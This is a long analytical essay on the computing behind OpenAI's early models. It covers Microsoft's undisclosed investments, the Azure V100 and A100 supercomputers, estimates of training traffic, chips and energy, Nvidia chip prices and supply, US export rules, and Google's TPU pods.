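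Microsoft can announce a $100 investment in every case, but with credits, or with cash that comes back, its net cost is only $40. If OpenAI fails, Microsoft loses $40 instead of $100, which is the protection against losses that worried the FTC's staff. If OpenAI succeeds and the contract counts the credits at face value, Microsoft's maximum return is a multiple of $100. A cap of seven times the investment would then be 17.5 times what Microsoft had spent.

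The example leaves out two things. First, Microsoft has to buy the machines before anyone can use them, so it pays much of the $40 early, to chip makers and builders. Second, the cost is $40 only if the machines would otherwise stand idle. If another customer would have paid the full $100 for the same hours, giving them to OpenAI costs Microsoft $100 in lost sales.

The amount of computing also depends on the price per hour. In 2016, $100 bought 87 GPU-hours at list price and 417 at the discounted rate OpenAI paid. The companies did not announce a rate in 2019, so "$1 billion" of computing could mean amounts that differ almost fivefold.

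The spokesman's denial may still have been accurate. Microsoft could have paid cash in 2019 on the understanding that OpenAI would spend much of it on Azure, which would not strictly be a credit. Those purchases should have shown up as Azure revenue, but The Information saw hardly any. Perhaps Microsoft's accountants did not count money that had come from Microsoft. Or perhaps the credits came with a second investment in 2021, which was still secret when The Information's article appeared. The article mentions software that generates code, text and images but no chatbot, so it probably predates ChatGPT. Bass's "previous investment" could also be the one from 2021.

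Microsoft very probably provided much of the combined value of the two deals as computing. The evidence does not show how the first billion dollars was split between computing and cash. OpenAI must have had some cash, because it had to pay its staff.

According to a TechCrunch report cited in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, Microsoft's credits were still covering much of OpenAI's training costs in the mid-2020s, while OpenAI paid mostly in cash to run its models for users.

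### The investment nobody announced

In February 2021 the companies were negotiating again. Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was happy to move a long way from the draft terms, and that he preferred "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". They closed a deal for up to $2 billion in March. Neither company disclosed it until January 2023, when Microsoft announced its third and largest investment.

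The CMA blacked out the amount in its decision. Quartz (2026) reports $2 billion, based on the trial. That fits Microsoft's stated total of $13 billion, which leaves $2 billion after subtracting the $1 billion of 2019 and the $10 billion of 2023. These figures are commitments, which Microsoft may have paid out over several years.

The new contracts replaced those of 2019 and allowed OpenAI to sell its technology itself. In court, Nadella mentioned this right as one of Microsoft's concessions, but according to the CMA, OpenAI did not have it at the start.

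In 2021 and 2022, Microsoft's publicly announced investment in OpenAI was $1 billion, but the actual figure was up to $3 billion. GPT-3 and the first trial of InstructGPT came before the second deal, and the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, about a year after it. OpenAI therefore had much more backing for that model than outsiders knew.

By 2022 Microsoft wanted OpenAI to bring in revenue. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president for applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. According to her deposition, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach that goal to justify the next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI, which had said in 2019 that it would not build commercial products, expanded its sales staff and its business with large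 companies.

Murati was relaying Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said, so the condition may have been looser than it sounded to staff. Meeting the $100 million target would have brought in only 1% of the investment under discussion, but it would have shown that customers would pay for language models. The Information put OpenAI's revenue from selling access to its models in the tens of millions of dollars. If that was the figure for 2022, OpenAI missed the target. Microsoft still invested the $10 billion in January 2023, after ChatGPT had provided much stronger evidence of demand.

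Nadella was preparing for the larger investment by April 2022, when he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM. Nadella testified that Microsoft was handing much of its core development to OpenAI and "taking a massive dependency" on it, so he insisted on access to the resulting technology. Over the three deals, Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reported.

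### What cash alone would not have bought

Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft had to use its own engineers to help design and build a single machine, for OpenAI alone, that was big enough for one very large training run. A laboratory with $1 billion in cash could have rented GPUs from any cloud company, but not necessarily in one machine of that size. According to GeekWire, Microsoft helped design and build the machine within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

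The deal also gave OpenAI priority for Microsoft's computing. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door". Because he was defending Microsoft in court, he had reason to stress what it had given up, and he may have been thinking of the later, larger deals as much as the first. Still, an ordinary customer could not have expected priority over Microsoft's own researchers.

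Other companies could have offered something similar. Google had the machines and had hosted OpenAI's Dota project, but it also had to supply two AI laboratories of its own. Nadella said that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI. It is unknown whether Amazon or any other company would have built a dedicated machine for OpenAI in 2019.

OpenAI received priority in exchange for agreeing not to buy computing elsewhere, even when Microsoft ran short. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT was at its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

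## The Azure supercomputer built for OpenAI

On 19 May 2020, at its annual developer conference, Microsoft announced the supercomputer it had promised OpenAI ten months earlier. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built 'one of the top five most powerful' supercomputers* (2020) presented it as the first result of the $1 billion investment. Microsoft described a single system with more than 285,000 CPU cores (general-purpose processors), 10,000 GPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits a second for each GPU server. Microsoft hosted it in Azure for OpenAI's exclusive use.

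By then the machine was probably about four months old, since GeekWire reported that the companies built it within six months of the July 2019 deal. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*, most supercomputers take much longer to design, and Microsoft saved time by using Azure's existing infrastructure and suppliers.

The number of CPU cores is unusually high for a machine meant only for language models. It had about 28 per GPU, while Summit, a US government supercomputer with the same type of GPU, had about seven. Even if Microsoft counted each physical core twice, as cloud companies often do, the ratio would still be double Summit's. Microsoft gave no reason, but my best guess is that the extra cores were for OpenAI's game research, because a program that learns by playing a game needs CPUs to run it. If so, OpenAI specified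 the machine for more than GPT-3.

### The "top five" claim

Microsoft said that the machine would rank among the five fastest supercomputers in the TOP500, which ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. Microsoft never submitted a result, and Kevin Scott told reporters that the company could not make definitive claims. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) also criticized Microsoft for not releasing the full specifications.

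The claim can still be checked roughly against two machines near the top of the list that used V100s, the GPU on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Summit had 26,136 V100s and scored 148.6 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). Sierra had 17,280 and scored 94.6. That works out to about 5.5 to 5.7 trillion operations a second per GPU, so 10,000 V100s should have reached 55 to 57 petaflops.

In TOP500's *November 2019* (2019), the current list at the time, the fourth-placed machine scored 61.4 petaflops and the fifth scored 23.5. Microsoft's machine would have placed fifth, even at half of Summit's efficiency. TOP500's *June 2020* (2020) ranked a new Japanese machine, Fugaku, first, which moved the 61.4-petaflop system to fifth and would have moved Microsoft's to sixth.

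So the claim was probably true for about a month, but the ranking is a poor measure of how fast a machine can train a language model. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, while language models can be trained with much shorter ones, which a V100 processes far faster. Its peak speed with shorter numbers is 125 trillion operations a second, so the 10,000 GPUs had a combined peak of 1,250 petaflops, more than twenty times the Linpack estimate. How much of that OpenAI could use depended largely on how well the GPUs worked together.

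### Splitting a model across GPUs

Ten thousand GPUs scattered across Azure's data centres could have run many small experiments, but they could not have trained GPT-3, which was too large for any one GPU. Its parameters alone took up 700 gigabytes, enough to fill 22 V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each, the most a V100 has. Training also requires storing, for each parameter, the latest calculated change and, in the usual method, two running averages of earlier changes. At four bytes per number, including the parameter itself, that makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes in total, which would fill 88 GPUs before counting any intermediate results. OpenAI may have saved some memory by storing some numbers in fewer bytes.

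There are three ways to divide the work, and large training runs usually combine them.

GPT-3 has 96 layers, which process the text one after another. Each has about 1.8 billion parameters, which take up 29 gigabytes at 16 bytes apiece, so a single layer nearly fills a V100's memory. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying large matrices. Eight GPUs can split the work within a layer by each holding an eighth of a matrix and calculating part of the answer, but they have to combine the parts before any of them can continue.

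A model's layers can be split among groups of GPUs. One group handles the first few layers and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. If all the text went through in one piece, only one group would work at a time, so engineers cut it into small portions and feed them in one after another. The later groups still wait at the start of each step.

A copy of the model spread over about a hundred GPUs uses only about 1% of the machine. To use the rest, engineers run many copies at once, each on different passages of text. The copies average their calculated changes before updating any parameters, so they stay identical.

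OpenAI's researchers wrote that they chose how to split GPT-3 within and across layers to minimise traffic between servers. They did not say how many copies of the model they ran, but it was almost certainly a good many, because spreading one copy over thousands of GPUs would have left most of them idle.

### What crosses the network in each step

GPT-3's published dimensions are enough to estimate the traffic. Between layers, the model represents each token by 12,288 numbers. A passage has 2,048 tokens, so at two bytes per number, each layer passes about 50 megabytes to the next. The table is based on a common way of splitting layers across GPUs, in which the GPUs combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward calculation and twice in the backward one.

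| How the work is split | What the GPUs exchange | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Within a layer | partial answers to matrix multiplications | 50 MB per passage, four times per layer: about 19 GB over 96 layers |
| Across layers | the output of one group's last layer, and the matching corrections on the way back | 50 MB per passage in each direction, at each boundary between groups |
| Across copies | the calculated change for every parameter | 350 GB per copy, once per step |

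How long this takes depends on the layout, which OpenAI did not publish, so these numbers are only an illustration. If each server has eight GPUs and each copy of the model occupies 16 servers, or 128 GPUs, the machine has room for 78 copies. A step of GPT-3's training covers about 1,560 passages, or 20 per copy, and requires 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the speed OpenAI measured, 24.6 trillion operations a second per GPU, the whole machine takes 13.7 seconds per step.

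Each server has to send about 43 gigabytes to average the changes across copies of the model. At 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, that takes a little under a second. At 10 gigabits a second it would take 35 seconds, and the GPUs would be idle most of the time. A run of 94,000 steps would then last more than seven weeks instead of about two.

The eight GPUs that share a layer can exchange their partial answers over short, fast links if they are in the same server. If they were in eight different servers, each server would have to send about 340 gigabytes per step over the network for this exchange alone, which would take nearly seven seconds, or half the step. This is presumably the traffic between servers that OpenAI's researchers were trying to minimise.

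Nidhi Chappell, who ran Azure's AI infrastructure, explained in a 2023 Microsoft article that the GPUs must finish exchanging their work before they can start the next part of the calculation. One slow link can therefore hold up thousands of chips, and the system has to keep working for weeks. She said that the clusters Microsoft built for OpenAI were larger than any the suppliers of the GPUs and network equipment had tested.

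Microsoft had little experience of its own at this scale. In early 2020 it trained Turing-NLG, then the largest publicly known language model, with 17 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA, the training used 256 V100s, while OpenAI's machine had about 39 times as many.

### Whether this machine trained GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper describes the hardware as V100 GPUs on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", but does not name the cluster or give the number of GPUs.

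OpenAI trained GPT-3 before Microsoft announced the machine. Yuan (2020), in *OpenAI Unveils 175 Billion Parameter GPT-3 Language Model*, described the GPT-3 paper on 29 May 2020, ten days after the announcement. OpenAI could not have trained the model, tested it on dozens of tasks and written a long paper in that time, but it could have done so if the machine was ready by January, as GeekWire's account implies.

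*Microsoft supercomputers*, Lockwood's collection of the company's public statements, quotes two executives who said in 2024 that the first machine Microsoft built for OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Scott dated the machine to 2020, while Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, dated it to 2019. Both dates make sense if the work began in 2019 and finished in early 2020. The executives were promoting Azure four years after the event, but I know of no evidence against their account, and it fits the type of GPU and the timing.

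The evidence that OpenAI used all 10,000 GPUs is much weaker. It comes from Patterson and colleagues, who needed a chip count to calculate their 14.8-day run time and, according to their appendix, took 10,000 from an Nvidia article. That article, apparently *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*, quotes the GPT-3 paper's sentence about the cluster and describes the supercomputer that Microsoft had just announced, but does not show how many GPUs the run used.

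If the cluster in the paper was this machine, then "part of" it means fewer than 10,000 GPUs, and the run took longer than 14.8 days. At the same speed per chip, it would have taken a month on 5,000 GPUs or two months on 2,500. OpenAI had about 18 weeks between late January and the end of May, so it needed at least 1,200 GPUs to finish in time, and more if it allowed a few weeks for testing and writing. It might also have started earlier, on the incomplete machine. A run of one or two months on a few thousand GPUs fits the evidence at least as well as two weeks on the whole machine.

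### Energy

The uncertainty about the number of chips hardly affects the energy estimate, because half as many GPUs running for twice as long use about the same amount. Patterson and colleagues calculated it from figures that OpenAI gave them. Each V100 drew 330 watts on average, including its share of the server's memory, processors, fans and network equipment. Cooling and other overheads in the data centre added 10%. The run needed about 3.55 million GPU-hours, so

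3.55 million hours × 330 watts × 1.10 ≈ 1,287 megawatt-hours

That was about two and a half times the combined total for the four large Google models in the same comparison. If all 10,000 GPUs had run at once, they would have drawn about 3.6 megawatts.

The paper's estimate of carbon emissions, 552 tonnes, is less reliable because Patterson and colleagues did not have the carbon intensity of the electricity at Microsoft's data centre and used the US average instead. The same run would have caused far lower emissions at a data centre powered mostly by wind or hydroelectricity.

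The run's utilisation was low, at just under 20%. In the illustration above, averaging the changes across copies took only about 6% of each step, so if the real layout was similar, most of the loss had other causes. Likely causes include GPUs waiting for data from their own memory or for their turn on the assembly line. In that case, a faster network between servers would have helped only a little, and the software that ran on the GPUs was a better place to look for savings.

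### The A100 machines that followed

OpenAI did later rewrite its software. In *GPT-4*, its March 2023 announcement of the model that succeeded GPT-3.5, OpenAI said that it had spent two years rebuilding everything it used for training and had designed a new supercomputer with Azure. It had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run" of the system. This account fits Scott's 2024 statement, also in Lockwood, that Microsoft delivered its next system for OpenAI in 2022 and that this system trained GPT-4.

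Microsoft published specifications for its supercomputer in 2020 but not for the new machine. A March 2023 Bloomberg report, republished by TechCentral, mentions "tens of thousands" of A100s, Nvidia's successor to the V100. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft’s AI Strategy Deconstructed* estimates about 25,000 and places the machine in Iowa, in two halls of one building with about 19 megawatts of power. That power figure is roughly five times what GPT-3's training run would have drawn on 10,000 V100s, but it is probably the capacity of the halls, not their average use.

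In October 2026, 19,200 used A100s appeared for sale on eBay. The listing mentioned a network card that only Azure uses, and the seller's warehouse was in Minnesota, which borders Iowa. Lockwood suggests the chips may have come from the Iowa machine. If so, SemiAnalysis's estimate is about right, since the sale may not have included every chip.

The best-known figure for the cost also comes from the Bloomberg report. Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, would not give a number but said it was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. This was not the cost of the machine that trained GPT-3 alone, although the report describes the project as the supercomputer that Microsoft agreed to build in 2019. The GPT-3 machine was ready in January 2020, before Nvidia announced the A100 in May, so it could not have contained any. Guthrie must have meant either the A100 machine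 or everything Microsoft had built for OpenAI up to then.

Even so, several hundred million dollars is at least six or seven times OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2018, which shows how fast the scale was growing. Microsoft bought the hardware and did not have to recover the whole cost from OpenAI. Guthrie said the design had started as a custom project, but that Microsoft had always meant other customers to use it. By 2023 Microsoft was selling access to the same kind of system and using what it had built for OpenAI to train and run its own models, including the Bing chatbot.

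According to the Bloomberg report, Microsoft was not sure at first that it could build such a large machine in Azure without it breaking. The GPUs all start work at the same moment, which Guthrie compared to turning on a microwave, a toaster and a vacuum cleaner in one kitchen. Engineers had to rearrange the servers on their racks to prevent power cuts. They cooled the machine with outside air where the climate allowed it and by evaporating water elsewhere.

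Microsoft was running smaller A100 clusters before it delivered OpenAI's. In November 2021 one of them, Voyager, ranked tenth in the TOP500, this time with an official result. It used 264 of Azure's standard A100 servers, or about 2,100 GPUs, less than a tenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate for the Iowa machine. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 a few months later, in early 2022. The new machine's arrival may well have determined when that model was trained, although OpenAI already had 10,000 V100s and could perhaps have trained a similar model on them more slowly.

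## Nvidia's V100 and A100: speed, price and supply

Both machines Microsoft built for OpenAI ran on Nvidia GPUs, the first on V100s and the second on A100s. The V100 had succeeded the P100. Each generation did more arithmetic per chip, so a training run of a given size needed fewer chips and less communication between them.

Nvidia announced the P100 in April 2016, the V100 in May 2017 and the A100 in May 2020, but laboratories often had to wait months after an announcement. In *Five Architectural Breakthroughs Enable Servers to Deliver Over 12x Greater Performance*, NVIDIA (2016) promised P100s from June in its own eight-GPU server, the DGX-1, and from early 2017 in other makers' servers. The V100 also reached Nvidia's own servers first, and the first delivery went to a medical research centre in Boston in September 2017 (Feldman, *NVIDIA Ships First Volta DGX-1*, 2017). The A100 was available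 sooner after its announcement. NVIDIA (2020) described it that day as in full production and already shipping.

Customers who rented from a cloud company usually waited longer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered V100s in October 2017 (AWS, 2017). Microsoft followed in March 2018, at first in one US region (Microsoft, *NCv3 VMs generally available, other GPUs expanding regions*), and Google began a public trial at the end of April 2018 (Feldman, *Google Expands Its GPU Cloud Options*, 2018). AWS opened general sales of the A100 in November 2020 (AWS, 2020), followed by Google in March 2021 (SiliconANGLE, *Google debuts A2 VMs powered by Nvidia A100 GPUs*, 2021) and Microsoft's Azure in June 2021, more than a year after Nvidia announced the chip. Microsoft was also preparing an A100 machine for OpenAI, which may have taken chips it could otherwise have rented out, though it had been slower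 than Amazon with the V100 too.

| | P100 | V100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 April 2016 | 10 May 2017 | 14 May 2020 |
| First shipments | June 2016 (planned) | September 2017 | May 2020 |
| On Amazon's cloud | not offered | 26 October 2017 | 2 November 2020 |
| On Azure | 1 December 2017 | 6 March 2018 | 1 June 2021 |
| On Google's cloud | trial September 2017, full service April 2018 | trial April 2018 | trial July 2020, full service March 2021 |
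| Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations a second) | 21.2 | 125 | 312 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 16 GB, later 32 GB | 40 GB, later 80 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 720 GB/s | 900 GB/s | about 1,600 GB/s |
| Links between GPUs in a server (NVLink) | 160 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| List price of Nvidia's eight-GPU server | $129,000 | $149,000 | from $199,000 |

### Where the V100's speed came from

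The biggest jump in peak speed, almost sixfold, came with the V100. Most of it came from the tensor core, a new kind of circuit built only for multiplying small matrices. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instances with Up to 8 NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPUs (P3)* explains that each core multiplies two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds a third matrix to the result. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations. A V100 has 640 tensor cores, so it does 81,920 operations at a time. It repeats this about 1.5 billion times a second, for a peak of 125 trillion operations a second.

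In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 was only about 50% faster than the P100 (15.7 trillion operations a second against 10.6 trillion). The sixfold gain therefore went only to programs that mostly multiplied matrices and could tolerate less precise numbers. Training a language model fits that description unusually well.

Nvidia advertised the A100 as up to 20 times faster than its predecessor, the V100. The A100's peak training speed is 2.5 times the V100's. Microsoft reported in *Azure announces general availability of scale-up, scale-out NVIDIA A100 GPU instances* that the A100 was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as a V100 "out-of-the-box", and reached 20 times only for specific workloads that use special features. Amazon claimed a speedup of up to three times. Both companies were selling access to A100s and had reason to promote them, so their lower numbers are probably closer to what a customer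 would see.

### Why memory and links matter as much

GPT-3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory during training. That would fill 175 of the original 16-gigabyte V100s, 88 of the later 32-gigabyte V100s, 70 of the first 40-gigabyte A100s, or 35 of the 80-gigabyte A100s that reached Azure in November 2021. With eight GPUs to a server, one copy of the model takes up at least 22 servers of the original V100s or five of the 80-gigabyte A100s. Splitting the model across more GPUs adds traffic between them, so a chip with more memory speeds up training even if it calculates no faster.

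Reading from memory also takes time. To stay at peak speed, a V100 has to do about 139 operations for every byte it reads, while a P100 needs only 29. Large matrix multiplications can manage this because they use each number many times. Simpler steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, use each number once, so the arithmetic circuits mostly wait for data. Nvidia had made the V100 almost six times as fast as the P100 on paper but raised its memory speed by only a quarter, which probably explains part of GPT-3's low utilisation. The problem remained with the A100, which has to do about 200 operations per byte.

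NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between the GPUs in a server, carries the data they exchange when they split the work of a layer. On the P100 it carried 160 gigabytes a second, about five times as much as the standard connection inside a server, and Nvidia nearly doubled that speed with each generation.

The network speed between servers depended on what the cloud company installed. In the earlier illustration of GPT-3's training, each server sends about 43 gigabytes to average the changes after every 13.7 seconds of calculation. Amazon's first V100 servers had a network connection of 25 gigabits a second, so the averaging would take 14 seconds. The GPUs would spend about half the run waiting unless the software could overlap the calculation and the averaging.

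Amazon raised the connection to 100 gigabits per second in 2018, which cuts the wait to 3.5 seconds, and to 400 with the A100, which cuts it to 0.9 seconds. Azure's A100 servers had 1,600. Some of this increase was needed just to keep up with faster chips. If the same number of GPUs runs 2.5 times as fast, the calculation takes 5.5 seconds instead of 13.7, so a 0.9-second wait adds proportionally more time.

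Cloud customers could rent V100s from October 2017, but not a machine suited to GPT-3. Such a machine needed thousands of the 32-gigabyte version of the chip, connected by a much faster network than Amazon was selling. Microsoft's machine for OpenAI had 400 gigabits a second of network bandwidth per server by early 2020, ten months before Amazon offered its customers the same speed.

### How many chips GPT-3 needed

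A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year, which has about 31.6 million seconds. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so

GPU-years = 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (speed per GPU × 31.6 million)

For the V100, the speed that OpenAI measured during the run gives 405 GPU-years.

No comparable measurement exists for the P100. Patterson and colleagues measured 6.7 trillion, but on only eight chips and with a model of 210 million parameters. A run on thousands of P100s would have lost more time to communication, so the table also gives the result at GPT-3's utilisation of just under 20%.

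The nearest equivalent to GPT-3 trained on A100s is OPT-175B, a model of the same size that Meta released in May 2022. Meta reported up to 147 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 47% of peak. The average was probably lower, since "up to" suggests a good stretch of the run. Laboratories also do not all measure utilisation in the same way. Microsoft tested 164 of its A100 servers with a version of the Linpack benchmark that allows low-precision arithmetic. They reached 142.8 petaflops, which is 109 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 35% of peak. Linpack involves solving equations rather than training a model, but the result makes an assumption of 30% of peak look reasonable.

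| Chip and assumption | Speed per GPU (trillion operations a second) | GPU-years for GPT-3 | GPUs for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, at GPT-3's utilisation | 4.2 | 2,390 | 29,000 |
| P100, at the speed of the eight-chip run | 6.7 | 1,490 | 18,100 |
| V100, as OpenAI measured | 24.6 | 405 | 4,900 |
| A100, at GPT-3's utilisation | 61 | 162 | 2,000 |
| A100, at 30% of peak | 94 | 106 | 1,300 |
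| A100, at the speed reported for OPT-175B | 147 | 68 | 820 |

The V100 cut the number of chips needed for a one-month run from about 20,000 or more to about 5,000, and the A100 cut it to between 800 and 2,000. The A100 itself accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the second reduction, and any further reduction came from using the chip better. OpenAI could have achieved some of that further reduction on V100s with better software in early 2020.

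### Price

Nvidia did not publish a price for the P100 or V100 alone, so estimates start from the prices of its servers. The Next Platform, a trade publication, took the list price of each DGX-1, subtracted $25,000 for the rest of the server and $20,000 for software, and divided the remainder by the server's eight GPUs. That gave $10,500 for a P100 and $13,000 for a V100. The same article also put the software at $30,000, which would lower both estimates by $1,250. Large buyers presumably paid less.

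In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever proposed that OpenAI buy 5,000 GPUs for at most $12 million, or $2,400 each. By The Next Platform's estimate, 5,000 P100s would have cost over $50 million, so Sutskever must have been thinking of much cheaper chips, most likely the cards that Nvidia sold to gamers.

Whole servers are easier to compare because their list prices are known. The P100 server cost about $760 per trillion operations a second of peak speed, the V100 server $150 and the A100 server $80. The V100 was the larger step on this measure too, as the price of peak speed fell by four-fifths between 2016 and 2017 and then roughly halved over the next three years.

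Buying enough servers at list price to train GPT-3 in a month would have cost at least $290 million with P100s, about $92 million with V100s and about $32 million with A100s at 30% of peak. These sums are the upfront price of the servers, not the cost of the run, because the owner can use the servers for other work afterwards. They exclude the network between servers.

### How scarce the chips were

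Nvidia's data-centre business was small when the P100 came out. The Next Platform put the business's sales at $151 million in the quarter after the launch and $409 million in a quarter about a year later. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so its fiscal 2020 is roughly calendar 2019.

| Fiscal year | Ended | Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | January 2019 | $2.9 billion |
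| 2020 | January 2020 | $3.0 billion |
| 2021 | January 2021 | $6.7 billion |
| 2022 | January 2022 | $10.6 billion |

Part of the jump in fiscal 2021 came from Nvidia's April 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment, and the rest came from selling more chips.

Nvidia's data-centre sales were flat in 2019, when Microsoft agreed to build OpenAI's first machine, so Nvidia is very unlikely to have been short of V100s. Ten thousand of them at $13,000 each would have come to $130 million, about 4% of that year's data-centre revenue. The order was not unprecedented, since the US government's Summit and Sierra supercomputers already held more than 43,000 V100s between them. If OpenAI had to wait for its machine, the delay was in funding and assembling it.

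The evidence for a shortage is stronger after 2020, but it is easy to overstate. The shortages that left gamers without graphics cards and stopped production at carmakers from late 2020 do not prove that A100s were scarce. Samsung made most of Nvidia's gaming chips of that generation, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the A100. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled in two years, so supply was growing rapidly, and any shortage meant that demand was growing even faster. Prices suggest moderate scarcity at most. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that GPU prices had typically fluctuated by a factor of about 1.5 since 2019.

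Much of the evidence for GPU queues is anecdotal. In 2017 The Next Platform described a waiting line for the P100 and V100 and pointed out that Nvidia, which also made servers, was at the front. It did not think Nvidia was assigning customers places in the line, and it gave no waiting times. Cloud companies also limit how many GPUs an account may start and raise the limit on request. A new customer could easily have mistaken this quota for a shortage, although it also protects the cloud company against unpaid bills.

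Large clusters were in shorter supply than chips. In November 2020 Amazon offered customers clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, which it said was twice as many as any other cloud company offered. At 30% of their peak speed, 4,000 A100s could train a model of GPT-3's size in about ten days. A customer still had to find that many free at the same time, though Amazon executive Dave Brown claimed the clusters made supercomputing "available to virtually everyone". Satya Nadella's testimony that Microsoft took scarce computing away from its own researchers to supply OpenAI is better evidence of a shortage, because he was under oath and could see both what OpenAI received and what Microsoft's researchers gave up. His testimony concerns whole supercomputers, which take time and engineers to build even when chips are plentiful.

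The large A100 orders that companies announced were well below what OpenAI probably received. Tesla said in June 2021 that it had a cluster of 5,760 A100s, and Meta said in January 2022 that it had 6,080 in a new research machine and would expand it to 16,000. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI's second machine had about 25,000, it would have cost roughly $620 million at the list price of Nvidia's servers. That fits Scott Guthrie's remark that the bill was probably larger than several hundred million dollars. That cost would be about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2022, a similar share to the V100 order.

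### The export limits

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell A100s and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. Nvidia warned investors that the restriction put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. In October the Commerce Department turned the restriction into a general rule that required a licence for chips that crossed both of two thresholds.

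The rule multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set one threshold at 4,800. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold, and the V100 scores 125 × 16 = 2,000. The other threshold was 600 gigabytes a second for the links to other chips, exactly the speed of the A100's NVLink. In November Nvidia began selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same peak speed and links cut to 400 gigabytes a second.

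The rule evidently reflects the fact that links between chips matter as much as the chips' speed. But the A800 complied with the rule by slowing only the links, and a buyer could make up for some of the loss by splitting the model differently. The limits did not affect any of the steps from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, because they applied to sales abroad and OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.5 in the United States months earlier.

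### Which runs needed which chip

GPT-2 could have been trained without V100s. If its training took 30 petaflop/s-days, which is within the range OpenAI gave, 150 P100s or about 40 V100s could have done it in a month. OpenAI already had 600 GPUs in mid-2017.

GPT-3 needed V100s or Google's TPUs. On 5,000 P100s, the number Sutskever wanted in 2017, training would have taken three and a half to six months, and a failure or a bad setting could have wasted much of that time. V100s cut the time to a month. They also made the run affordable, since it would have cost $8.8 million at the $2.48 an hour that Google charged for a V100 in 2018. The V100 had been on the market for more than two years when OpenAI trained GPT-3, so its release date did not determine when the run happened. The larger-memory version and a suitable network came later, and could have delayed the run until 2018 or 2019.

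The two stages of extra training for the largest InstructGPT model add up to about seven GPU-years on V100s. Fewer than a hundred V100s could have done the computation in a month, though holding several large models in memory at once would have required more.

It is harder to tell which chips OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5 without a compute figure. At the speed reached in training GPT-3, 10,000 V100s would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, six times what GPT-3 required. Unless GPT-3.5 needed more than that, OpenAI could have trained it on the existing V100 machine without waiting for A100s.

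The case for waiting is much stronger for the next model, GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute either, but a run using 50 times as much compute as GPT-3 would have taken two years on 10,000 V100s. On 25,000 A100s at 30% of peak, it would have taken about eleven weeks.

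## Google's TPU pods and how Google divided them

Google could do its largest training runs on its own chips, called TPUs, instead of Nvidia's. It announced the first TPU in May 2016, but that version could only run models that were already trained. The second version, TPU v2, could also train them, and Google began using it in May 2017, the same month Nvidia announced the V100. By June 2019, Kevin Scott at Microsoft was worried about Google's training infrastructure. Yet after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Google took more than a year to train a comparable model.

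### How a pod works

Most of a TPU's speed comes from its matrix units, each a grid of small circuits with 128 rows and 128 columns. Numbers enter at the edges and move from one circuit to the next, and in each clock cycle every circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The chip reads a number from memory once and uses it many times as it crosses the grid, which eases the memory problem that limited the V100.

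One matrix unit does 16,384 multiplications and as many additions per tick, or 32,768 operations. TPU v3, which Google began using in 2018, has four of them and runs at 940 million ticks a second, so its peak speed is

4 × 32,768 × 940 million ≈ 123 trillion operations a second

That is almost the same as the V100's 125 trillion, but the V100 uses 640 separate 4×4 units. Large grids waste capacity when matrices are too small to fill them, but the matrices in a large language model are big enough.

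Google also changed how the chip stores numbers. A standard 16-bit number uses 5 bits for its scale and 10 for its digits. Google's format uses 8 and 7, so it covers a much wider range of sizes with less precision. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google had found range mattered more than precision for neural networks. Training produces many tiny corrections, which a format with a narrow range can round to zero.

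The 1,024 chips in a v3 pod form a grid of 32 by 32, and each connects directly to its four neighbours. Links at the edges wrap round to the opposite side, so the chips there also have four neighbours. Each link carries 70 gigabytes a second in each direction. The chips pass on data meant for other chips, so the pod needs no separate network switches.

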